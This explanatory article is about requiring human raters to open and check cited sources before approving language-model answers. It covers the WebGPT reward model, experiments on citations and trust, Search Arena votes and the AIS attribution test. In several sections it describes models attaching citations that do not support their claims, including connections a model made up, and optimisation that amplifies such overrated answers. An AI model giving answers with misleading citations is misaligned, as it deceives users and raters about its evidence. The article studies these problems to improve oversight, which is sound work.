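# Requiring raters to check cited sources before approving model answers

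## What does it mean to require raters to check sources?

A rater is a person paid to judge a language model's answers. Developers use these judgments to evaluate the model and to train it. Many answers now include citations, usually links to web pages. In a source check, the rater opens a link and decides whether the page supports the claim next to it. A verification requirement is a rule or piece of software that prevents the rater from approving an answer until the source check is done. Without this requirement, a rater can approve an answer just because it has citations.

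### An answer with three citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited search engines that answer in prose with linked citations instead of returning a list of pages. One of their examples is a question about the latest discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope. The first sentence of the answer describes the telescope's purpose and has no citation. The next claim is that Webb captured the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet outside the solar system) and also photographed the Pillars of Creation, a formation in the Eagle Nebula. This claim is followed by links to NASA and CNN. The last sentence, about plans to study the next interstellar object to come by, has its own NASA link.

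A rater who reads only this text has little to object to, because it is fluent, specific and on topic, and two of its three links lead to NASA. If a form asks whether the answer is helpful and informative, the rater would most likely tick "agree" or "strongly agree". Liu and colleagues point out that people who know little about the telescope will struggle to spot the unsupported part, and those are the people likely to ask the question.

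A rater who opens the pages records something different. The page on the interstellar object fully supports its sentence. The CNN page supports only the part of its sentence about the Pillars of Creation, so it counts as partial support. The NASA page cited for the exoplanet claim gives no support. It describes how astronomers used Webb to confirm a rocky planet called LHS 475 b from its transits, the dips in a star's light when a planet passes in front of it. This method produces a curve of brightness over time, not a photograph, and the picture of the planet at the top of the page is an illustration.

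The claim is also false. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first image of an exoplanet in 2004, according to NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010). Google's chatbot Bard made the same mistake in February 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported that Google's shares fell nearly 8% after the error became news.

The mistake may come from Webb's first direct image of an exoplanet, taken in 2022, which NASA (2022) announced as the telescope's "First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World", a phrase that is easy to misread. Kelvey (2022) covered the same picture for the Independent in *Nasa reveals first ever image of planet outside our solar system*. The headline alone seems to confirm the false claim, but further down Kelvey explains that the Hubble telescope had already photographed other such planets. A rater who opened the article but read only the headline would have approved the claim, so a source check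 has to include reading the page.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

A mistaken approval matters more when developers train on the ratings, because the mistake then affects answers that no rater looks at. If developers only averaged the ratings into a score, one mistake would hardly matter.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave an early and fairly complete account of how this works for answers with sources. WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's model GPT-3 that could search the web and quote from pages. Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with its references, and recorded which was better overall, or that the two were equally good. A collection of such records is called preference data. The team used it to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a question and an answer with its references and returns a single number. The difference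 between two of these numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the raters' recorded choices as well as possible.

Suppose a rater compares the Webb answer, which mentions the exoplanet, with a duller one that mentions only the Pillars of Creation, and prefers the Webb answer without opening any sources. Training on that preference raises the Webb answer's score and lowers the other's. The record looks the same as one from a careful rater, so nothing in the data marks it as a guess. With enough such records, the reward model can learn to give high scores to impressive claims with NASA links beside them, whether or not the linked pages support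 them.

In the last step, Nakano and colleagues tried two ways of optimising against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, they adjusted the answering model so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In best-of-n selection, they left the answering model unchanged, drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question and kept the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-n is the easier case to calculate. Suppose a model puts an attractive but unsupported claim in one draft in 64, on average, and the reward model scores any such draft above all the others. The chance that 64 independent drafts include at least one with the claim is 1 − (63/64)^64, or about 64%, so a flaw in 1.6% of drafts would appear in about 64% of the answers that reach users. These numbers are invented, and no real reward model is so consistently wrong, but optimisation generally amplifies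 whatever the raters overrated.

### Support, reliability and truth

A rating protocol has to separate three questions that "Is this answer right?" combines: whether the cited source supports the claim, whether the source is reliable, and whether the claim is true. The variations on the Webb example in the table show that the answer to one question can be yes while the answer to another is no. The blog in the table is invented.

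| Claim | Cited page | Does the page support it? | Is the source reliable? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb took the first direct image of an exoplanet | NASA on LHS 475 b | No | Yes | No |
| Webb took a direct image of an exoplanet in 2022 | NASA on LHS 475 b | No | Yes | Yes |
| Webb took the first direct image of an exoplanet | A blog that repeats Bard's error | Yes | No | No |
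| The Very Large Telescope took the first image of an exoplanet | NASA on 2M1207 b | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A source check usually tests only whether the source supports the claim, a relation called attribution. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a widely used test for it, in which a statement passes if a reader would affirm "According to this source, [statement]". They avoid absolute judgments of factuality and leave the quality of the source to other measures. Liu and colleagues adopted the same test and warned that verifiability is not factuality. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) asked veterinarians and veterinary students to compare claims with source excerpts, regardless of whether the claims were correct. A vet who knows that a dose is right still has to answer "no" if the excerpt does not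 support it.

Asking raters to check whether a source supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true, is mostly a practical choice. Nakano and colleagues did not require their raters to research the facts independently, because they thought this would be difficult and subjective. Comparing a sentence with a page is a more limited task, and two people have a fair chance of doing it the same way. However, a claim that accurately repeats an error in its source will pass the check.

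Assessing a source's reliability can be a separate task from checking whether it supports a claim. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) describes this approach for Wikidata, a structured database and sister project of Wikipedia. In one task, raters looked for the claim on the cited page. In the other, they classified the page's author and publisher (a government site, an academic paper and so on). The researchers then used Wikipedia's policy to decide which kinds of source count as authoritative, so raters didn't have to judge which sources to trust.

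WebGPT's raters scored the trustworthiness of references in a separate step, but their instructions also defined a "supported" claim as one that either has a reliable reference behind it or is common knowledge. This definition is stricter about sources than Rashkin and colleagues' test and looser about common knowledge, so figures for "supported" claims from the two protocols are not directly comparable.

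### How strict a requirement can be

Protocols differ considerably in how much they leave source checking to the rater's discretion. The weakest protocols that provide sources put links or extracts beside the answer and let the rater decide whether to use them, so they do not require checking. Raters can also be given no sources. When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit, they removed the citations and told raters not to click on any links, though raters were to use a search engine for claims that were not obvious to them.

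Written instructions are a stronger form of the requirement. Liu and colleagues instruct raters to read as they would when proofreading, because a fluent answer can contain slight inaccuracies that are hard to notice. Instructions take almost no effort to add, but if the form records only a verdict, it looks the same whether the rater read the page or guessed.

Software can make the approval wait. The approve button stays grey until the rater has clicked on every link, and perhaps until each page has been open for some seconds. Published examples of exactly this lock are hard to find for answers with citations, but pieces of it exist:

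- In the interface of Liu and colleagues, raters can exempt a sentence that needs no source, such as a question to the user. They cannot exempt a sentence with a citation, because its checkbox is fixed.
- In *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web, raters write out questions and answers that supply the evidence, and are to choose a label for the claim only after that. They also have a button to report and skip an article that fails to load within a minute. Any lock needs something similar, or dead links bring the work to a halt.

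What a lock establishes is that somebody clicked. It can't tell whether they got past the headline.

Asking the rater to mark or copy the supporting passage closes much of that gap. Liu and colleagues had raters paste in the smallest set of sentences that justified a verdict of full or partial support. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), raters see the source split into sentences and select up to three that give the strongest evidence for or against the claim. On the NASA page about LHS 475 b, the nearest match is a sentence saying that Webb's spectrograph "captured the planet easily and clearly with only two transit observations". A hasty rater could take "captured" to mean "photographed", but the record now includes the sentence alongside the claim, so anyone reading it can ask what a transit observation is.

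Raters can get around this requirement too. Liu and colleagues let them leave the box empty when the support comes from an image or from the article as a whole. This exception is reasonable, but raters can use it to avoid finding a passage. The form also requires no passage for a verdict of "no support", so rejecting a citation takes less work than approving it. A tired rater who would have approved bad citations under a plain instruction might therefore reject good ones under this requirement.

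In the strictest arrangement, a second person audits the check. The auditor can repeat it from scratch or look only at the passage the rater marked, which is faster but misses anything elsewhere on the page. Auditing everything roughly doubles the work, so the obvious compromise is to audit a sample. Liu and colleagues collected three sets of judgments on 250 answers and one set on the rest. Nakano and colleagues completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater to monitor agreement. The Wikidata project used planted items, tasks to which the researchers already knew the answer, which replace part of an audit.

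### Compliance rate, overturn rate and time cost

Whether a requirement works is a matter of measurement, and three quantities matter:

- The compliance rate is the number of source checks that raters carry out, divided by the number that the protocol requires.
- The overturn rate is the number of approvals that raters withdraw after the source check, divided by the number of answers they had approved before it. This needs a verdict from before the rater opens anything. The form of Liu and colleagues comes close, since raters score an answer's helpfulness with the citations hidden and judge the citations afterwards.
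- The time cost is the extra rater time that the checks take, per answer or per withdrawn approval.

Each of these measures can mislead on its own. Compliance may be 100% even if raters only opened the pages and didn't read them. A low overturn rate can mean that the answers were good or that the checks were shallow, and a high one may include approvals that raters withdrew wrongly, for example because a page would not load. Raters can also keep the added time low by not checking.

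Two projects can have the same overturn rate but be left with very different numbers of bad approvals. In each of two hypothetical projects, raters have approved 100 answers with one citation apiece, and they notice the problem in three-quarters of the bad citations they check. In the careful project, 20 citations are bad and raters carry out 80% of the checks, so they check 16 bad citations and withdraw 12 approvals. In the careless project, 40 citations are bad and raters carry out 40% of the checks, so they also check 16 and withdraw 12. The overturn rate is 12% in both, but 8 bad approvals remain in the careful project and 28 in the careless one.

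Including time makes the comparison more misleading. If a check takes five minutes, the careful project spends 400 minutes on checking, or 33 per withdrawn approval, and the careless project spends 200, or 17 per withdrawn approval. The careless project looks better on both overturn rate and time, and only the compliance rate shows that it is careless.

Time also limits how many answers a team can rate. In 100 hours, raters can get through 1,500 answers at four minutes each without checking sources, or 600 at ten minutes each with checking. Whether the 600 checked ratings train a better model than the 1,500 unchecked ones depends partly on how many of the unchecked approvals are wrong. The overturn rate gives an estimate of this if the raters actually did the checks.

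## What do people approve when nobody makes them open the sources?

When people aren't required to check an answer's sources, most don't, and they tend to rate the answer higher if it has citations. The evidence that people skip the sources is strong, but published summaries overstate the evidence that even worthless citations win approval. Researchers who compared scientific answers preferred those with fewer citations.

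### A randomised experiment on citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and had each of them ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the software cut them to three sentences. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it on a slider from 1 (least) to 10 (most).

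Ding and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to see no citations, one or five with every answer. For participants who saw citations, a second random draw decided whether these were valid or random. The chatbot used neither kind to produce its answer. For valid citations, the software searched Google for the finished answer and attached the top one or five results. For random ones, it attached addresses it had found for other participants' earlier questions. Ding and colleagues don't describe any check that the valid pages supported the answers, so "valid" here means roughly "on topic". Both kinds looked the same on screen, with a bracketed number that revealed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it.

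The mean trust rating was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between none and one is about a sixth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of the ratings), which is small. The difference between one and five is too small to distinguish from zero. Ding and colleagues had expected five citations to earn more trust than one, and suggest a single citation may be enough to reassure people.

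They also conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their own regression, which estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others fixed, supports this only weakly. Having citations added 0.39 points, and their being random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. With roughly 870 ratings of answers with random citations and 1,064 of answers with none, and ratings this spread out, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

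The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is odd, because participants could only discover that a citation was random by hovering over it, and they hovered on about one answer in ten. For hovering to lower the overall average by 0.27, the answers they hovered on would have had to lose nearly three points each. But the answers with random citations that participants hovered on had a mean rating of 7.55, well within a point of everything else. A likelier explanation is that the people who happened to get random citations were slightly less trusting to begin with. The published analysis code treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences between groups look more statistically reliable than they are. The main result has the same weakness, although that effect is larger and is based on all the participants.

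The checking figures don't depend on any of this. Of 1,976 answers with at least one citation, participants checked 193, or 9.77%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once in their ten questions. That included 25% of those who saw one citation per answer (24 of 96) and 58% of those who saw five (59 of 101). Some of that difference may be accidental, since a mouse is more likely to pass over a row of five citation numbers than over a single one. Checking did not become rarer over the ten questions, whereas it would have if people had started out careful and then got bored.

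This experiment counted hovering over a citation as checking it, though hovering shows a page's address but not its contents. A participant who hovered over the exoplanet citation in the Webb answer would have seen a NASA address and had good reason to feel reassured. So 9.77% is best read as a generous upper limit on the share of answers these participants checked in any useful sense.

Participants who hovered over citations also tended to give lower ratings. Because they chose when to look, the link could mean that looking at citations makes people more sceptical, or that people who already doubt an answer are more likely to look. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation. They draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them, so they treat a check as a sign of distrust. The topic of a question could also affect both the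 rating and the urge to look. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to decide at random which answers people check.

The same problem affects their comparison of checked answers that had random citations (mean 7.55) with uncited answers (7.73). The difference was not statistically significant, and Ding and colleagues take this to mean that a random citation adds no trust once someone has looked at it. They may be right, but the checked answers had made someone curious, while the comparison group was all uncited answers, whether or not they had made anyone curious. Participants who hovered over a random citation rated later answers about as highly as before. If raters behave like this, a bad citation they notice will lower their approval of that answer but won't make them warier of the next.

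### Citations in public votes

Rating trust on a slider is quite different from making the comparisons that developers train on. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected such comparisons on a public website. A visitor typed a question, two anonymous models with web search answered side by side, and the visitor could vote for one, call a tie or mark both as bad. Visitors could click the citations. Over seven weeks from March 2025, the site gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from people in 136 countries. The voters judged answers to their own questions and were not paid raters.

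To find out which features are associated with winning, Miroyan and colleagues used the same kind of formula as WebGPT's reward model, where the scores were the general strengths of the two models. For each feature, they added a term, β × d, to the difference between the scores.

Here d is how far A's answer leads B's on the feature, on a normalised scale, and β is a coefficient fitted to the votes. If β is zero, the feature makes no difference. If the two models are equally strong and A's answer leads by one unit on a feature with a β of 0.29, A's chance of winning is 57% instead of 50%.

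The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.21, so voters tended to prefer answers with more of them. To test whether it mattered if the citations supported their claims, the team downloaded the cited pages for about 800 conversations and had a language model label each pair of claim and citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so additional irrelevant citations went with about as many extra wins as additional supporting ones. In the example of two equally strong models, the chance of winning would be 57.2% with the supporting citations and 56.7% with the irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

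These numbers are consistent with voters reacting to the presence of citations and not to what the cited sources contain, but they don't prove it. Miroyan and colleagues describe the analysis as purely correlational. Longer answers also win more often (coefficient 0.33), and they have room for more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues don't mention adjusting for length when they describe the fit for supporting and irrelevant citations, so part of both coefficients may be due to length.

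The label "irrelevant" is also broader than it sounds. When the team inspected such cases, they found loosely related sources, claims that went slightly beyond what the page said, and connections that the model had made up. The labelling model had no option for partial support, so a page like CNN's in the Webb example, which backs half of its sentence, had to get one of the three labels. A voter could open such a page, skim it and be satisfied. The near-equal coefficients might therefore reflect shallow checking as well as no checking. Miroyan and colleagues list votes, conversations and retrieved addresses in the released data, but not clicks on sources.

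### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed two collections of votes on scientific questions and got a different result. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, covering 23 models. ResearchQA has only 169, all comparing the same two models, by annotators with or working towards PhDs.

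Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity as entropy:

diversity = −Σ p_i × log₂(p_i)

where p_i is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and so does an answer that cites the same four papers twice each. Their model also took account of the answer's length and how much of its content was missing from the rival answer. The effects below are changes in the chance of winning, in percentage points, when an answer's lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

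| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| More citations in total | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| More mismatches between citations and reference list | not measured | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Greater length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |

In both collections, researchers preferred answers that used a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. For comparison, Search Arena's coefficient for the number of citations is equivalent to about +5 points between equally strong models, although the scales differ slightly.

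Access to the sources doesn't explain why the two groups differ, because both had it. Hou and colleagues confirm that the researchers could read the sources in both collections, and Search Arena's voters had clickable links. The analysis doesn't measure whether anyone opened a source. Judges may also penalise extra citations without reading anything. Hou and colleagues ran four language models as judges on the SciArena pairs, without access to the cited papers, and two of them penalised higher citation counts, as the humans did. One of the two, a model trained specifically to judge answers, did so by 12.8 points, far more than the humans.

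Expertise is a more plausible explanation. A researcher may see four papers in one bracket as padding, while a member of the public may see them as a sign of thoroughness. The largest human citation penalty in ResearchQA is for mismatches, such as a citation numbered 7 when the reference list stops at 6, which an attentive rater can notice without opening any sources. The kind of question probably matters less. On Search Arena, the preference for more citations was strongest for questions that called for analysis, which are arguably the closest to scientific ones, so a change of topic alone probably would not reverse it.

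Much of the disagreement may come from how the two teams set up the comparison. SciArena's figure holds diversity fixed, so "more citations" largely means citing the same sources again, which voters have little reason to reward. Search Arena's figure also includes the appeal of additional sources. In SciArena, both models in a pair worked from the same retrieved papers, while Search Arena's models took in different numbers of search results. Those that took in more cited more sources, and in one case the version with more search results also won clearly more often (63.9% against 57.6%). Some voters may have been rewarding better-researched answers that also happened to have more citations.

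Neither of Hou and colleagues' measures covers whether sources support the claims they're cited for. A diverse set of citations can still be irrelevant, so their results don't contradict Search Arena's finding about irrelevant citations. The results also don't show that researchers check the sources. Hou and colleagues warn that experts can judge citations lazily, and they recommend giving people explicit criteria for citations or tools that bring up the key passages.

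### How often users follow a citation

Google users rarely clicked on the sources cited in AI-written summaries when browsing on their own, with no one asking them to judge anything. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses March 2025 browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track them. Google put an AI-written summary, with links to sources, at the top of 18% of their searches. Users clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

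The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, and most summaries had at least three. It also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, and Google may have changed some of them by then. But even if Pew missed four clicks out of five, the true rate would be 5%.

People report clicking on sources much more often than Pew observed. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in several countries, 33% of those who had seen AI answers to their searches said they always or often click on the links, and another 37% said they sometimes do. The survey counted people and Pew counted visits, so the figures needn't match, but they are hard to reconcile. Suppose the 33% clicked on only one answer in ten, which is a lenient reading of "often", and nobody else ever clicked. If everyone saw the same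 number of answers, the overall rate would still be 3.3%, over three times what Pew recorded.

Other surveys give different numbers, partly because their respondents differ. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 4% of all respondents across 27 markets, including those who had not seen chatbot answers, say they always or often click through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a UK study by the polling company Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. Ipsos did the study for a publishers' association, whose members lose money when readers don't click. The browsing records are better evidence of how often people check than any of these surveys, since people have an obvious motive to say they do.

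Users are only a rough guide to paid raters, who may have reasons to check sources both more and less often. Someone who googles a museum's opening hours may get what they need without opening a source. A rater is there to judge, may have instructions to check and can lose work for judging badly, which should push their checking above 1%. But users pick their own questions and often know enough to spot a strange answer, while a rater may get a question about veterinary doses followed by one about tax law. A rater who is paid per answer also loses money on every page opened. Ding and colleagues' participants fall between the two groups, since they were paid to rate answers but weren't told to check. They hovered on fewer than one cited answer in ten.

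### How the display of sources changes checking

One simple way to get people to check more might be to make the sources easier to see. *Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026) tested this with 372 people, also recruited through Prolific. Each participant wrote a short essay, with help from a chatbot that searched the web, on a policy question such as whether the US should provide universal health care. They had to exchange at least four messages with the chatbot and cite at least four sources. The software recorded every hover and click, and how long participants spent reading.

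All participants saw numbered citations in the chatbot's text, and He and Liu randomly assigned each participant to one of four ways of seeing a source's details (its title, website and a short extract). The figures are averages per participant over the whole session. The hovers column is the total of hovers over the citation numbers and over the cards with the details.

| Display | How the details appear | Hovers | Sources opened | Reading time |
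|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 24 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a pop-up over the citation | 23 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | In a full list below the answer | 36 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | Beside the text, level with the citation | 41 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

The chatbot showed each participant about 26 citations. Counting every click as a different source, participants opened at most 5% of them with the hover card and 17% with the collapsible list. They cited between five and six sources in their essays under every display. The average participant in the hover-card group therefore cited at least four sources without opening them, even though the task was about using sources. Participants varied widely around these averages, with a few reading for minutes and many hardly reading at all.

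The display that hid the details got people to open the most sources. He and Liu suggest that expanding a list is a deliberate act that commits people to reading. But participants with the collapsible list may have clicked simply because they couldn't see a title or an extract otherwise, while the others could already see an extract and felt that it was enough. An extract may well be enough for a quick impression of a source, but it often won't be enough for a source check, because an extract chosen to describe a page may not contain the passage that supports or undermines the claim.

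Making the sources more visible did not detectably change how much people trusted the chatbot. It did have some effect on the essays, which He and Liu scored automatically for critical thinking. Compared with the collapsible list, the sidebar was associated with lower scores when the chatbot cited few sources and higher scores when it cited many. The two designs had equal scores at about 18 citations, calculated roughly from the published coefficients.

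Participants also did little more than the rules required. About 61% stopped as soon as they had exchanged the four compulsory messages. He and Liu set minimums for messages and citations but not for opening sources, which participants did least.

The results also depend on what a team counts as checking. Ding and colleagues counted hovers, and the sidebar ranks first by that measure, but the collapsible list ranks first by the number of sources opened. Hovers are less reliable because a mouse crossing the screen will pass over a column of large cards. Since He and Liu planted no wrong citations, neither count can be used to tell which display would have helped people catch one.

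## How does an attribution check work, step by step?

Few people open sources unprompted, so a verification requirement has to make raters open them and then tell raters what to decide about each one. A common choice is Rashkin and colleagues' "according to this source" test, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The test is harder to apply than it sounds, because raters can disagree about what the claim means, how much reasoning they may add to the source, and what to do if the source supports only part of the claim.

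### The "according to" test

In the formal definition, s is a statement, t is the time the system makes it, and P is the part of a document collection, such as a paragraph or a table, that the system gives as its source. The statement is attributable to P if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. Rashkin and colleagues don't set that level, so a team checking medical answers could require more confidence from its raters than a team checking film trivia would.

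The test applies only to a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that people can understand once they know when it was stated. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, although it became true only in late 2016. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify, because "he" could be anyone. "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't specify when in his life.

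Sentences like these are common in conversations. Before applying the test, the rater has to rewrite the sentence, at least mentally, so that it keeps its meaning but makes sense alone. The rewritten sentence is called an explicature. In Rashkin and colleagues' main example, a user asks a chatbot for George Harrison's first solo album and learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the chatbot answers "he was 25 years old". The explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

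The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968, but not his age. The rater has to subtract 1943 from 1968 to get 25, then check that Harrison's birthday had passed by November. If the album had come out in January 1968, he would have been 24 and the claim would have failed. Rashkin and colleagues count the claim as attributable because their definition allows arithmetic and conclusions that combine several facts from the source.

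Other inferences are less safe. Another of their examples is the claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, which add up to 558. But the rater has to know already that these films make up the trilogy, and has to assume that all three times are for the cinema versions, because the source specifies this only for the first film. Rashkin and colleagues tell raters not to add assumptions, but accept that differences in background knowledge will affect such judgments.

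### Why raters don't see the source at first

Raters don't need to learn the formal definitions. They answer two yes-or-no questions in a fixed order:

1. The screen shows the answer and any conversation before it, but not the source. The rater decides whether all the information in the answer is understandable. If it isn't, the task ends.
2. The source appears, and the rater decides whether it supports all the information in the answer.

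Raters can also flag a task, for example because the text is garbled or the source requires expert knowledge. Flagged tasks don't count towards the scores.

One of the training examples shows why the order matters. In a summary of a news article, seismologists put "the magnitude" at 7.9, but the summary never mentions what had this magnitude. A rater with the article open would know that an earthquake had hit Kathmandu and might not notice the omission, because people are used to filling such gaps in conversation. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial for making raters strict about unclear answers.

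Interpreting the answer before seeing the source probably also makes raters stricter about support, although Rashkin and colleagues claim only an effect on clarity. The NASA page cited for the Webb telescope's "first direct image of an exoplanet" is headlined "NASA's Webb Confirms Its First Exoplanet". A rater who sees that headline first might take the claim to be about Webb's own first exoplanet and look no further. A rater who has already understood the claim to mean that nobody had photographed an exoplanet before is less likely to reinterpret it to fit the page. The instructions also require raters to ignore the source when they work out what the answer claims.

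An answer passes only if the source supports everything in it. In another training example, an answer dates the opening of the New York subway to late 1904, but the source gives only the year. The answer fails because the source doesn't support the word "late", even though the subway did open in October 1904.

Rashkin and colleagues reason that if any part of an output lacks support, the whole output does too. Judging the whole output also catches errors that raters would miss by checking each statement separately. For example, two statements in a summary may each match the article but together put events in the wrong order, or leave a "he" referring to the wrong person. The score is crude, though, because a long summary with one unsupported date gets the same "no" as a complete invention.

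An irrelevant answer can still pass. One model, asked when the "British invasion" in pop music happened, listed the bands involved. Raters passed the reply because the source supported the list. A project that uses this test therefore needs a separate rating for whether the answer addresses the question.

### Training and agreement

Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time raters in Hyderabad, India, none with a background in linguistics. The raters first completed a pilot of 50 to 100 items and had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers used these justifications to find errors in the raters' reasoning, then gave the raters feedback and revised the instructions. They inspected some of the later ratings, settled difficult cases that the raters had collected, and added the recurring ones to the guidelines.

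A project lead on the rating team also audited samples of the finished ratings and judged 96% to 99% of them to be good, depending on the task. The 99% comes from an audit of 4% of the ratings of chatbot answers, and the 96% from an audit of 26% of the ratings of table descriptions. Rashkin and colleagues consider the 96% the most representative because that sample was larger. The first batch of news summaries scored only 67%, based on a handful of judgments, and later batches reached 100%.

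For reliability, five raters judged each item, and the majority verdict counted. On the support question, any two raters gave the same answer 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. Some of this agreement is due to chance. On the news summaries, two people who answered at random but said "yes" as often as these raters did would agree about 65% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.69 and 0.79.

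Raters agreed less with experts than with each other. Two of the paper's authors served as the experts, rating 50 chatbot answers and 50 news summaries and discussing them until they reached a consensus. On support, raters matched this consensus 78% of the time for the chatbot answers and 86% for the summaries. When they differed, the experts tended to be stricter. On whether a summary was understandable, raters matched the experts only 60% of the time, which was no better than chance. Raters who have trained together can be lenient in the same way, and measuring their agreement with each other won't detect this.

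Many of the disputes over chatbot answers were about names. One question asks for a charity that the musician John Mayer works for, and the answer names the Back to You fund, which he created in 2002. The source has a matching sentence but calls the founder only "mayer". The raters accepted this, but the experts didn't, because the source might be about a different Mayer. The experts seem too strict here, since the same passage says the fund auctions "exclusive john mayer items".

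In a similar case, the answer was about awards won by Ann Veneman, and the source referred only to "she" and "veneman". Three of the five raters rejected the answer. If the source is even vaguer, such as one that refers to a golf tournament only as "the event", raters are supposed to flag the task, which removes it from the scores. So an incomplete name can lead to a pass, a fail or no result. A written rule about names would prevent much of this inconsistency, and Rashkin and colleagues found that they had to set such standards in their instructions.

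### Answers with several citations

Rashkin and colleagues tested outputs that each came with one source. A web answer can have several citations in one sentence and none in the next, so Liu and colleagues extended the test. Their raters first remove the sentences that don't need a source. For each citation in the remaining sentences, they open the page and choose a verdict:

- Full support means that the page supports all the information in the sentence.
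- Partial support means that the page supports some of it, and the rest is missing or contradicted.
- No support means that the page doesn't support any of it.

If a sentence has more than one citation, the rater then imagines all the cited pages merged into one and decides whether that page would fully support the sentence. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the benefits of cycling, with one citation for better cardiovascular health and another for lower cholesterol. The two pages support the whole sentence only when combined, and a system shouldn't lose points for combining them.

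These verdicts go into three formulas:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / statements that need a source

citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their sentence. T_ps is the number that give partial support, counted only when a sentence's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. F1 is a type of average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two. An answer with one well-sourced sentence and nine unsourced ones has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, so its F1 is 0.18.

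Here is an invented answer with four statements, all of which need a source:

| Statement | Its citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with full support | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | Two, each with partial support, sufficient together | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | One, irrelevant | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | None | No | None to count |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/4, or 75%. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.60.

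The scores depend heavily on the combined verdict for statement 2. If the rater decides that a small detail is missing from both pages, the statement is no longer fully supported and its two citations stop counting. Recall and precision both fall to 1/4, and F1 falls from 0.60 to 0.25.

The rule for partial citations can also lower an answer's scores when the system adds a citation that helps readers. Suppose the system adds a third citation to statement 2, and the cited page supports the whole sentence by itself. The two partial citations then no longer count, so precision falls from 3/4 to 2/5 and F1 falls to 0.44.

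The Webb answer has a recall of 1/3 because only the sentence about the interstellar object has full support. Its precision is also 1/3. CNN's page supports the part about the Pillars of Creation, but that citation doesn't count toward precision because no cited page supports the rest of the sentence.

Liu and colleagues recruited their raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Candidates had to read the guidelines and judge five answers, and the researchers gave each one personal feedback. The 34 raters in the main study agreed on 95% of decisions about whether a sentence needed a source, and on 82% of decisions about whether a citation supported it. The second figure is lower than in Rashkin and colleagues' study, but Liu's raters had more than two verdicts to choose from and had to search whole web pages.

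### Claims within sentences, and partial support

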